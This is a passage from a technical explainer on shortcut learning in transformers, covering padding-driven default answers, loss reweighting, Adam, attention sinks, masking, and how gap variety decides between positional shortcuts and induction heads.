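The lead of 8 is an assumption, and training might never produce it. Many models have an output bias, a trainable number added to each logit whatever the input. A bias of 5.25 on NONE gives the same constant prediction and the same loss of 0.31 without using padding. The bias can also change quickly, because no attention weight multiplies its gradient. Attending to padding would then reduce the loss little further, so the scores can stay level, which leaves the right value with its weight of 0.1. Two models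 with identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how easily they can learn the rest of the task.

### Giving rare examples more weight

One possible remedy is to multiply the loss on the rare examples. In task two, a factor of 19 gives the 5 per cent of examples whose answer is a value the same total weight as the 95 per cent whose answer is NONE. Applying this factor after padding has gained its lead changes the score gradient from −0.0034 to −0.065, which is still about a sixth of its size when the scores are equal.

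Weighting the rare examples about 120 times as heavily would make up the difference, but they would then carry 87 per cent of the total weight. The best constant prediction would give NONE a probability of only 0.13, so until the model learned to distinguish the two kinds of sequence, it would usually predict a value instead of NONE when the key was absent.

Reweighting is more promising when applied from the start of training. With the factor of 19, the best constant prediction gives NONE a probability of 0.5, and padding has to raise NONE's logit by only 2.3 instead of 5.25. Writing NONE is wrong on half of the examples by weight, which weakens the feedback loop before NONE's logit gains a large lead. Once the model has learned the intended rule, the weights hardly matter because every example has a loss near zero.

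Reweighting works less smoothly for very rare failures. If they make up 0.1 per cent of examples, each must be weighted by a factor of 999 for them to carry half of the total weight. A single failure would then carry 94 per cent of the weight in its batch, and most batches would have none. Sampling the failures more often gives them the same average emphasis with less variation between steps. Both approaches require someone to identify the failures first, which is simple when the answer shows which examples they are but harder when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Neither approach works if the shortcut fits every training example, because there are no failures to emphasise.

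### What Adam changes

The argument so far is based on plain gradient descent, in which a gradient 120 times smaller gives a step 120 times smaller. Most transformers, however, are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient on a parameter shrinks by the same factor, the factor cancels and the step stays the same size.

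Adam helps considerably in task two. Padding's lead shrinks the gradients on the other scores in every sequence, whether or not the key is present, so Adam cancels much of the reduction. But the entries of W_Q and W_K receive gradients from all the sequences, and Adam can't separate the rare matching signal from the rest.

Adam also makes the rarity of a gradient matter less. If a parameter gets a gradient only from failures that appear in one batch in 16, its average step under plain gradient descent is 16 times smaller than if the gradient came in every batch. Under Adam it is only about four times smaller, because Adam divides the average gradient, which falls 16-fold, by the square root of the average squared gradient, which falls fourfold.

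The cancellation fails when gradients are very small, because Adam adds a constant, commonly 10^−8, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If padding led by 20 units, the right value's weight would be about 2 × 10^−9, and the constant would dominate its gradient.

*What Transformers Learn* shows how much the optimiser can matter on another small task, deciding which of two symbols is more frequent. Adam solved the task with vectors of a single number, and the solution worked at every length tested. Plain stochastic gradient descent needed vectors of at least 15 numbers to begin learning, then levelled off at about 95 per cent accuracy. *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, a post on the same experiments, suggests that Adam's separate step sizes work better when gradients pull different parameters in different directions. The task involves neither padding nor rare examples,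 so it supports the general point about optimisers more than the specific account given here.

### Heads with nothing to read

Heavy attention to an empty token is common in models that have learned no shortcut. A resting position like those Elhage and colleagues observed is called an attention sink when it receives a large share of the attention from many queries, regardless of the text. The sink is often the first token.

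*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In one such task, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on the start token, which acts as the sink, at non-trigger positions. If it attended to ordinary tokens there, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, but the head needs those same values to compute the average at the trigger. A model can solve the task without a sink by using a kind of attention whose weights need not sum to one. Trained models behaved consistently with the proofs.

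Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to key-based retrieval, which resembles task two. A head that copies a value only when a key matches needs a default position to attend to when none does. On the 95 per cent of sequences without a match, a plot of its attention would look the same as one of the shortcut.

The size of the value vector separates some of these cases. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image transformers. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size, so the heads that attended to them wrote almost nothing. Others had value vectors of ordinary size, and the heads that attended to them added the same vector at many positions. Setting the value vectors to zero made little difference for the first kind and a substantial difference for the second. Padding that writes NONE is of the second kind.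 Setting its value vector to zero, a simple form of activation patching, would show whether NONE comes from the padding or from an output bias.

A sink that writes nothing can still interfere when the head has something to read. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value is zero, the head's output equals its weighted average over the other positions multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. The 96 unmasked fillers in the earlier example interfered in this way. The sink also shrinks a_j for every other position, which weakens their learning signal just as padding does in task two. A sink is harmless if the head stops attending to it when the right token appears.

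Padding may become a sink by accident. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama-2 creates its first-token sink. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a neuron then adds very large numbers to that token's vector, which draws attention in later layers. The first layer also mistakenly marks long runs of one repeated token in the same way. Unmasked padding is such a run, which may partly explain why it disrupted Llama-2 in Himelstein and colleagues' tests. However, the output in those tests broke down after far fewer repeats than the hundreds that Yona and colleagues used.

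### What masking fixes and what it leaves

A padding mask removes the shortcut in task one. The later head can't attend to the fillers, so full-length and shorter sequences no longer differ in any way it could use. The mask has to be in place during training, because adding it afterwards to a model that already relies on padding would remove the source of its answers for the 95 per cent of sequences it gets right.

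The mask also has to cover every route by which information moves between positions. In an ordinary transformer, attention is the only one. *MaBERT* (2026) combines attention with layers that carry a running state from token to token, and padding can contaminate that state. Masking the input to those layers was not enough, because feedforward layers and the residual stream could put nonzero numbers back at the padded positions, so the model also resets these positions to zero after each block.

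In task two, masking removes one source of NONE, but the model still has a reason to learn it, because NONE is right in 95 per cent of sequences. The start token, the query token or an output bias can supply it instead. If the start token does, it can build up the same lead over the right value and weaken its gradient in the same way. Ran-Milo warns that penalising attention to a sink may lead the model to recreate it elsewhere. An alternative is to let a head attend to nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a version of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so that the weights can sum to less than one. This version cut the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. It removes the need for a sink, but a model could still learn to write NONE by default.

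Hiding padding from attention also doesn't remove it from the loss. If the training targets include padding, the model learns how much of it to predict. The transformers in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) had to write a result and then pad it to 70 tokens. When the result was unusually short, they often stopped too soon, adding about as much padding as they had seen in training. *VoidPadding* (2026) deals with models that fill in a fixed number of blank positions and learn to pad short answers with end-of-text tokens. It gives padding its own token, so that the end-of-text token marks only the end, and uses the predicted padding to determine whether the answer needs more room.

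Even when padding is masked out of both the attention and the loss, a model can still infer the length of a sequence. A head that spreads its weight evenly over n real tokens gives the start token a weight of 1/n, which later layers can use. In task two, length may help to predict the answer. If the query names one of 100 possible keys at random, the key is absent from a list of one pair 99 per cent of the time, and from a list of nine pairs 91 per cent of the time. A model can therefore lower its loss slightly by varying the probability it assigns to NONE with the length of the list, without comparing any keys. Masking cannot remove this cue, but the designer can remove it by making absent keys equally common at every length.

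## Position or content: how variety in the data decides

When a shortcut fits every training example, there are no failures to weight more heavily or sample more often, but the training data can still determine whether a model learns the shortcut. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a retrieval task in which a positional rule and an induction head both give the right answer on every training example. They proved that how much the distances in the training sequences vary determines which of the two a small transformer learns.

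### Copying what followed a trigger

Each sequence contains the same trigger token twice. The model has to predict the output token, which follows the first trigger, when it reaches the second. A sequence consists of ℓ1 irrelevant tokens, the trigger, the output token, ℓ2 more irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. The irrelevant tokens and the output token are random draws from the non-trigger tokens in the vocabulary. The output token is at position ℓ1 + 2, and the second trigger is at position T = ℓ1 + ℓ2 + 3.

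In each training sequence the two gaps have the same length, ℓ, which can vary between sequences. This puts the second trigger at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. If ℓ = 3, for example, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the answer is at position 5. A model that always copies the middle token therefore gets every training example right without using the trigger, which makes this positional shortcut a full-fit shortcut.

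The shortcut fails when the two gaps are unequal. With gaps of one and five, the sequence still has nine tokens, but the answer moves to position 3, and the shortcut copies an irrelevant token from position 5. Kawata and colleagues say that a model generalises out of distribution only if it ranks the right answer first on every sequence the task allows, whatever the gaps are.

The model has to learn "copy the middle token" as a list of separate rules, because each position has its own unrelated vector. It must learn that position 9 should read position 5, that 11 should read 6, and that 13 should read 7. But matching the trigger works the same way at every length. The main result follows from this difference.

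### The first gradient step: learning to copy

The model has one layer with one head and no feedforward part. The vector at each position has three blocks, which hold the position, the token there, and the token before it. A previous-token head would normally provide the information in the third block, so one layer is enough for an induction head. A single matrix, W_KQ, replaces W_K and W_Q, and W_V writes directly to the logits. W_KQ and W_V both start at zero. Training takes one gradient step on W_V, then one on W_KQ.

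Before the first training step, all attention scores are zero, so each of the T positions gets a weight of 1/T. Each of the N tokens in the vocabulary gets a probability of 1/N. The gradient on the right answer's logit is 1/N − 1, which is close to −1 when the vocabulary is large. This step therefore adds the average of the sequence's vectors to the part of W_V that controls the answer's logit.

The answer token always appears in two places in that average, as the token at position ℓ + 2 and as the preceding token at position ℓ + 3. The rest of the sequence is unrelated to which token is the answer, so it mostly cancels out over many examples. After this step, reading a position raises the logits of the token there and the token before it by about the same amount. The model has learned to copy, but it still reads all positions equally.

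### The second gradient step: learning where to read

The gradient on an attention score, a_j g·(v_j − o), now determines where the head will attend. All the weights a_j are still 1/T, and only positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 reliably raise the logit of the right answer. The second step therefore raises the scores of those two positions by an amount proportional to 1/T.

Gradient descent can't change these scores directly. It has to change W_KQ, which links features of the position where the query comes from to features of the positions it reads. The query comes from the second trigger. Its reliable features are its position, T, and its identity, which we can call w. The positions to read also have reliable features: they are ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, and the first of them comes right after w. The output token itself differs between sequences, so its links average out. For a fixed gap and a single trigger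 type, the main part of the result is

W_KQ ∝ (1/T) (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3} + prev_w)(p_T + tok_w)ᵀ

Here p_j stands for position j, tok_w for "this token is w", and prev_w for "the preceding token is w". Multiplying out the brackets gives a link from position T to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, which is the positional shortcut, and a link from the token w to positions preceded by w, which is the induction head. It also gives two mixed links, one from position T to positions preceded by w and one from the token w to fixed positions. Kawata and colleagues leave the mixed links out of their simplified account but keep them in the proofs.

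Both mechanisms therefore appear in the same step. When the gaps vary, the step averages this result over all of them. Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, and let T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3. Without the mixed links,

W_KQ ∝ Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/T(ℓ)) (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3}) p_{T(ℓ)}ᵀ + (Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/T(ℓ)) prev_w tok_wᵀ

In the first term, which describes the shortcut, each gap length strengthens a different positional link, so each link gets signal from only one length. For example, if the final trigger is at position 9, only the link from 9 to 5 is active, and the links from 11 to 6 and from 13 to 7 contribute nothing. In the second term, which describes the induction head, every gap length strengthens the same matching link.

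### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarise this comparison in the max-sum ratio, which divides the largest single contribution by the total:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

The values of R below use 1/ℓ in place of 1/T(ℓ), which changes the ratio only by a bounded factor. If the gap is always 3, only one length contributes, so R = 1. If the gap is equally likely to be any length from 3 to 8, the equal shares cancel, and R is 1/3 divided by 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8, or about 0.27.

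Long gaps also lower the ratio. For gaps spread evenly from 13 to 18, R is about 0.20, although there are still six lengths. Attention starts out spread over all T positions, so a sequence's contribution to the second step is proportional to 1/T, and short sequences produce stronger positional links than long ones. When the gaps are all long, their contributions are more nearly equal, so R is lower.

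The number of trigger types, N_trg, has the opposite effect. Each trigger needs its own matching link, which only one in N_trg training sequences strengthens. The positional links don't depend on which trigger appears, so every sequence of a given length strengthens them. The table gives the strengths for two trigger types, calculated from the formula above with the exact T(ℓ).

| Gaps in training | Strongest positional link | Matching link for each trigger |
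|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The positional link is twice as strong as the matching link when the gap is fixed, but only half as strong when the gaps vary. Kawata and colleagues trained models on both distributions, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and two triggers, and plotted W_KQ. The fixed gap produced a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a comparatively weak link between matching triggers. The varied gaps produced many weak positional links, and the matching links dominated.

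In this simplified calculation, the strongest positional link wins when R is greater than 1/N_trg. The theorem also accounts for the mixed links and smaller corrections, so it locates the threshold less exactly. It gives a lower and an upper bound, each between fixed multiples of 1/N_trg. The model is right on every allowed sequence when R is below the lower bound, and fails on at least one when R is above the upper bound. The second step is large enough for the softmax to turn a twofold lead in score into nearly all of the attention weight, so the stronger link almost entirely determines the answer.

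The proof of failure uses a special sequence in which all irrelevant tokens are the same token, u. The model reads the middle of the sequence and outputs u. This proves that a failure exists, but doesn't show how common failures are.

### What the matching link can't do

The second mechanism is an induction head only in a loose sense. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues tested on random sequences could match any repeated token, whereas here W_KQ stores one link for each trigger type in the training data. A token that never served as a trigger never produced a query in training, so the corresponding part of W_KQ is still exactly zero. The model therefore doesn't generalise to new triggers, although it does generalise to new distances.

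More variety therefore isn't always better. Varying the gaps weakens the shortcut, which has to store each length separately, but varying the triggers weakens the intended rule, because this model has to store each trigger separately too. A model that could learn a general test for "same token" might share what it learns across triggers, but the theorem does not cover such a model.

### The cheapest training data

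Longer gaps lower the max-sum ratio, but training then takes more compute, because the compute for attention grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the distribution that minimises the average of ℓ² while keeping R at or below 1/N_trg. The solution uses only gaps from 1 to N_trg and gives each a probability proportional to its length. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each probability divided by its gap is 0.1, so all four positional links get equal support and R is exactly 1/4.

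Evenly distributed gaps are much less efficient, especially if they start at 1, because the shortest gap then dominates. The table compares three ways to meet the same limit for four triggers.

| Distribution of gaps | R | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, probability proportional to length | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 to 10, equally likely | 0.23 | 53 |
| 1 to 31, equally likely | 0.25 | 336 |

With eight triggers, an even distribution of gaps starting at 1 would have to extend to 1,674. The required range grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the shortest gap stays at 1, but only linearly if the shortest gap grows in proportion to the number of triggers.

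The distribution that minimises compute per sequence shows only roughly what good training data looks like. It treats the threshold as exactly 1/N_trg, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open. The proofs also assume gaps of at least 4, while this distribution includes gaps starting at 1. It also ignores how many sequences training needs. In the version of the theorem for finite training sets, the sufficient number of examples is higher when the gaps are more varied. For gaps spread evenly over K lengths, the number for the second step grows in proportion to K.

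### Two predicted errors

Kawata and colleagues tested the theory by training the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences for every pair of minimum and maximum gaps between 3 and 15. The gaps within each training sequence were equal, and all lengths in the chosen range were equally likely. They then tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. Each test sequence had a total length that the model had seen in training, so the positional link for that length could mislead it.

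Accuracy on these conflict cases tended to rise as the maximum gap increased. With more trigger types, the models needed a larger maximum gap to succeed, as the theory predicts. Raising the maximum while keeping the minimum fixed makes the gaps both more varied and longer on average, so this trend doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of length.

The theory also predicts which wrong answers a model should give. Suppose a model trained on gaps from 3 to 8 is tested on a sequence with gaps of 2 and 10, where the final trigger is at position 15 and the right answer is at position 4. One predicted error is to copy the token at position 8, the middle of the sequence, where the answer would be if the gaps were equal. Kawata and colleagues call this the pseudo-trigger error, and it comes from the positional links.

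The other predicted error is to copy from position 5, where the answer was in the shortest training sequences. This leftmost error occurs regardless of where the final trigger is. It comes from the mixed link between the trigger's identity and fixed positions, which is strong for short gaps because of the factor 1/T. The model has to learn this link separately for each trigger type, so the error is most likely when there are few types.

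Both errors appeared in the trained models. The pseudo-trigger error was more common when the minimum and maximum gaps were close together, and both errors declined as the maximum gap increased. The counts include cases where the predicted wrong token happened to match the right answer, so they somewhat overstate the errors.

### A more ordinary transformer

Real training takes many small steps and changes all the parameters together. Kawata and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers with separate query and key matrices, feedforward parts and residual connections. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. These models had no built-in information about the preceding token, so they had to learn to move it between positions. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, one of them a trigger, and the training set had 32,768 sequences.

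More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both positional errors. The change from shortcut to induction head was more gradual than in the one-layer model. These results suggest that the effect of variety doesn't depend on the two-step training procedure, though the exact threshold might. The experiment used only one trigger type, so it didn't test whether more triggers make the intended rule harder to learn.

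Training stopped as soon as accuracy on new sequences of the same kind as the training data exceeded 90 per cent, so the results describe the rule a model has learned by that point. Longer training might have changed the rule. Experiments on line heuristics in variable lookup address this possibility more directly.

### Which kind of variety matters

All the models in these experiments represented each position with its own vector. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts would arise in models that encode the distance between tokens instead. That probably depends on what varies in the data, the tokens' positions or the distances between them. Suppose the first gap varied widely but the second was always three. The final trigger would appear at many different positions, but the answer would always be four places before it. A model with separate position vectors would need many links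 to exploit this pattern, while a model that encodes distances would need only one.

To weaken a positional shortcut, a designer therefore has to vary the quantity the model would use to store it. This remedy has the advantage of needing no conflict cases. Copying the middle token was always correct in Kawata and colleagues' training sets, yet models still learned the intended rule when the gaps varied enough. If the designer can generate sequences with unequal gaps, adding them to the training data is more direct. Researchers have done this with rare sequences in flip-flop tasks.

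### More data or more varied data

Earlier theoretical work found that the amount of data could also determine whether a model relies on position or content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single attention layer that reads sentences of two random tokens. The target is a weighted average of the tokens. The weights depend partly on the tokens' positions and partly on their content, and a parameter sets the balance between the two.

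Calculations show that the solution with the lowest training loss depends on the ratio of training examples to entries in each token's vector. This solution attends by position below a critical ratio and by content above it. The critical ratio rises as the positional part of the target becomes larger, because the content part is then harder to detect. A plain linear layer that could use only position did better than the attention layer while the attention layer used the positional solution. The attention layer overtook the linear layer only when it had enough data to use content.

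In that task, position explains only part of the target, so more examples make the rest easier to learn, whereas in trigger copying with equal gaps, position explains the whole target. The theorem of Kawata and colleagues applies even with unlimited training data, so removing the shortcut requires changing the distribution rather than adding more sequences from the same narrow one.

Cui and colleagues also describe which solution is best, but training doesn't necessarily find it. In their main experiments, gradient descent reached the positional solution when it started near the position vectors, and the content solution when it started near the target's own weights. From random starting points, it could reach either solution or get stuck elsewhere.

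### A race between two mechanisms

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies how training determines which of two mechanisms a model uses. The models read sequences generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence comes from one of K chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities. K measures how varied the training data are.

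A model can predict the next state with a statistical version of an induction head, which finds every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages what came next. This works for any chain. Alternatively, the model can memorise the K chains, infer which one produced the sequence, and recall that chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this second mechanism with activation patching. When they inserted the internal summary of a sequence from one chain while the model processed a sequence from another, the model predicted with the first chain's probabilities.

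Recognising a memorised chain works on new sequences from the training chains but fails on new chains, so it is a shortcut if the task allows new chains. Unlike copying the middle token, it can achieve a lower training loss than the induction head, because recalling a chain's exact probabilities is more accurate than estimating them from the sequence.

All the models began by predicting from how often each state had appeared. They then started to memorise if there were fewer than about 94 chains, and developed an induction head if there were more. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting point. In 64 runs with 94 chains, most models either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

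Memorisation and the induction head are in a race. More chains slow down memorisation, but the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Gibson and colleagues describe the output as a weighted mixture of the two mechanisms' predictions. Training gives more weight to whichever mechanism currently predicts better. The gradient that reaches each mechanism is multiplied by its weight, so the one that falls behind also learns more slowly. A small head start can therefore settle the outcome, even if the other mechanism would have been better in the end. Padding's early lead similarly weakened the signal for the right token.

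Two interventions support this account. In the first, Gibson and colleagues reduced the learning rate of the attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs. This left the architecture and the model's possible solutions unchanged but roughly doubled the number of chains required for the model to rely on an induction head rather than memorisation. In the second, they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain had produced each sequence, which raised the required number about tenfold.

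Kawata and colleagues' one-layer model has previous-token information built in. A transformer usually has to learn that information while the shortcut is already developing, and the first intervention also shows that a delay can change which rule it learns. Gibson and colleagues studied how this learning starts in a simplified model without feedforward parts. Attending to the previous state and matching it with the current state are mainly useful in combination, so when both are near zero there is almost no gradient on either. Small correlations in the sequences start the learning. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. As Gibson and colleagues had predicted, when they removed that correlation by resampling the second-to-last state, attention to the previous state grew with the square of the training time rather than linearly.

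Researchers had disagreed about whether models generalise rather than memorise because memorisation is too slow or because they have too little capacity. An earlier paper, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, favoured speed. Gibson and colleagues find that both matter, at different levels of variety. Speed sets the boundary at about 94 chains, while capacity seems to set a second one at about 7,000, beyond which the model can't store enough chains for memorisation to be useful. The second figure is extrapolated from how long models trained on fewer chains took to memorise them, and another method gave about 5,000.

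Between the two boundaries, the induction head forms first, but memorising the chains eventually gives a lower training loss. With 1,000 chains, for example, a model that has an induction head would replace it with memorisation if trained for long enough.

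## Why simple rules come first, and whether training moves past them

Kawata and colleagues stopped training once accuracy passed 90 per cent, so their experiments show which rule a model learns first but not whether it keeps that rule. A common argument is that the model will keep it. Several rules fit most of the training data, and the simplest one lowers the loss soonest. Once the model answers most examples well, the gradient towards the intended rule weakens, so training stays with the simple rule.

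The argument starts from the premise that two rules fit every training sequence, which tasks like trigger copying guarantee. The rest of the argument depends on the model and the data. Experiments support the claims about which rule the model learns first and about the weaker gradient, but several contradict the conclusion that the model keeps that first rule.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules first, or to learn nothing else. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digits. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced performance to chance,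 while shuffling the photographs left it perfect. Larger networks and averages of several networks behaved the same way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) has since found a way to make networks use the photographs, so the networks were able to use them but the earlier training didn't lead them to.

The claim that networks learn simple rules first is circular if "simple" just means "learned first". *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* independently defines a rule as simple if a network can express it with few units, such as neurons or attention heads. Human intuition is a poor guide to what a network learns first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers on arithmetic and found that they often learned the higher-place digits of an answer before the lower ones, the reverse of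 how people add by hand. A web page on the same study, *shattered compositionality* (2026), reports that larger models also learned addition in this order.

A rule with more parts can take longer to learn because its gradients start smaller. Suppose a rule's effect on the output is the product of several parameters that all start at 0.01, and the loss falls one-for-one with that effect until the effect reaches 1. The gradient on each parameter is then the product of the others. With one parameter, the gradient is 1 from the start. With two, each parameter grows at a rate equal to the other's value, so both grow exponentially from 0.01. With three, each grows at a rate equal to the square of that value, which is only 0.0001 at the start.

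| Parts that must work together | Initial gradient on each part | Time until the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 99 |

A head that copies the second token works by itself, whereas an induction head also needs a previous-token head.

The order also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the heads of a simplified attention model without softmax grow one at a time while the others stay near zero. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, removes this order. The analysis covers linear models, so the result is less certain to hold in a full transformer.

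### What transformers learn first

Language models also learn simple statistics first. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) created artificial versions of a text collection, each preserving only the relations among a limited number of tokens at a time. They trained a transformer to fill in missing words in the real text and tested it on the artificial versions throughout training. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all of them. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the versions that preserved only relations among a few tokens, but kept improving on the one that preserved relations among more tokens.

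Rende and colleagues also cite evidence that the Pythia language models first learn how often each token occurs, and then which tokens tend to follow which. The Markov-chain models that Gibson and colleagues studied made the same change. With many chains, the loss stayed flat for a while before dropping abruptly.

In a simplified transformer with three attention layers, Rende and colleagues saw the last layer, which can affect the prediction directly, learn first and the first layer learn last. In a two-layer version, they showed that the gradient on the earlier layer contains the later layer's weights as a factor, so an earlier layer that starts at zero can't change until the later one has. This is another case of the product effect, which delays any mechanism that spans two layers.

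Heads within a layer can also start by learning the same pattern. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes heads that all compete to learn the most important position to read, then specialise one after another.

### Output before attention

Part of the delay arises within a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studied a one-head model trained to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol, without the symbol being specified. Training first changed the output weights, which determine how each symbol affects the answer. The attention scores began to change only later.

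If the output weights treat all symbols alike, every position contributes the same thing to the output. The difference v_j − o in the earlier formula for the score gradient is then zero everywhere, so the gradient provides no information about where the head should read.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a model can solve the task after one gradient step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention scores, then more training of the output weights. If the attention step comes first, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol, however well the output weights are trained afterwards. They also tested the order of these steps on other tasks, including a simplified induction task in which each position already holds the preceding token. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 runs.

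| Training order | Finding a symbol | Simplified induction |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 100% | 100% |
| Attention step, then output | 76% | 26% |
| Output step, attention step, then output | 100% | 100% |

The order mattered less when the model had to detect two symbols and had four heads. Training only the attention then reached 94 per cent, about the same as the three-stage method. With several heads and random starting weights, one head's output may already distinguish a target symbol by chance. Large transformers have many heads, so the order may matter less for them too.

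Until the attention has learned where to read, the model can learn only rules that work from a rough average of the input, such as always giving the most common answer. Always answering NONE in the earlier lookup task is one such rule. A model can therefore begin with a default answer simply because it can learn that first.

A model can keep changing while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add each number in a list to the one before it. The first output is a copy of the first number, and the model learned that part early. The loss then hardly moved for a while, but attention on the right positions was already rising. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Starting with fully trained attention weights removed the plateau, but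 starting with trained feedforward layers or embeddings did not. Their main model had no softmax in its attention, so softmax saturation can't be the only cause of such plateaus.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a more general theory. Its first example is a network trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line can separate them, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line is enough, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, even though a curved boundary would leave a wider margin. Longer training, Adam and several standard forms of regularisation didn't change this.

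Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof assumes a network wide enough to behave like a linear model with fixed features, so it doesn't cover an attention head that is still learning which positions to attend to.

In the shifted example, the straight line classifies every training point correctly. A shortcut that fails on some training examples leaves more gradient. Suppose there are 100 examples and 26 possible answers. An untrained model gives each answer a probability of 1/26, so the gradients on the right answers' logits have a total size of 96. If the model learns a shortcut that is right on 95 examples and gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95, the total falls to 9.7, with about half coming from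 the five examples the shortcut gets wrong. If the shortcut is right on all 100 and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99, the total falls to 1.0.

If the shortcut sometimes fails, starvation may therefore only delay the intended rule rather than prevent the model from learning it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested this in *Complexity Matters* (2024), using ordinary two-layer networks with an unlimited supply of new examples. The label always matched a complex feature and usually matched a simpler one. The networks took longer to learn the complex feature when the other feature was simpler or more reliable. The delay changed little until the simpler feature's reliability passed a threshold, and then grew steeply. Even when the two features agreed 99 per cent of the time, the networks eventually learned the complex one perfectly. They used largely separate groups of neurons for the two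 features, and the neurons for the simpler one remained after they were no longer needed.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports the same order for coloured images of digits, in which the colour usually predicts the class. The network relied on colour early in training and on the digit's shape later. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, reduced its reliance on colour.

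### Looking up variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports the most detailed test in a transformer. Each input is a program of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line asks for z, the model has to follow the chain back to 8. Chains of one, two, three and four steps are equally common, and the other lines contain distractors.

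Wu, Geiger and Millière generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer from scratch, making 15 passes through the data in batches of 64. The model went through three phases during training.

| Training steps | Test accuracy | What the model did |
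|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Guessed a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Gave the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Followed the chain of assignments |

In the middle phase, accuracy was above 90 per cent when the answer was on line 1, about 65 per cent when it was on line 2, and much lower when it was on other lines. The second major rise began around step 14,000. Five more runs from different random starting points went through the same phases at similar times.

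The early lines were informative because of how the programs were generated. Line 1 had to assign a digit, because no variable existed yet. Each later line had a 70 per cent chance of referring to an earlier variable, and the generator chose which chain to extend with a probability proportional to the cube of its length. A two-step chain was therefore eight times as likely to grow as a one-step chain. A chain that started on line 1 had the most time to grow, and the longer it got, the more likely it was to be extended again. The generator chose the queried variable with the same weighting, so the answer was often on line 1, especially for long chains, whereas an answer one step away could be on any line.

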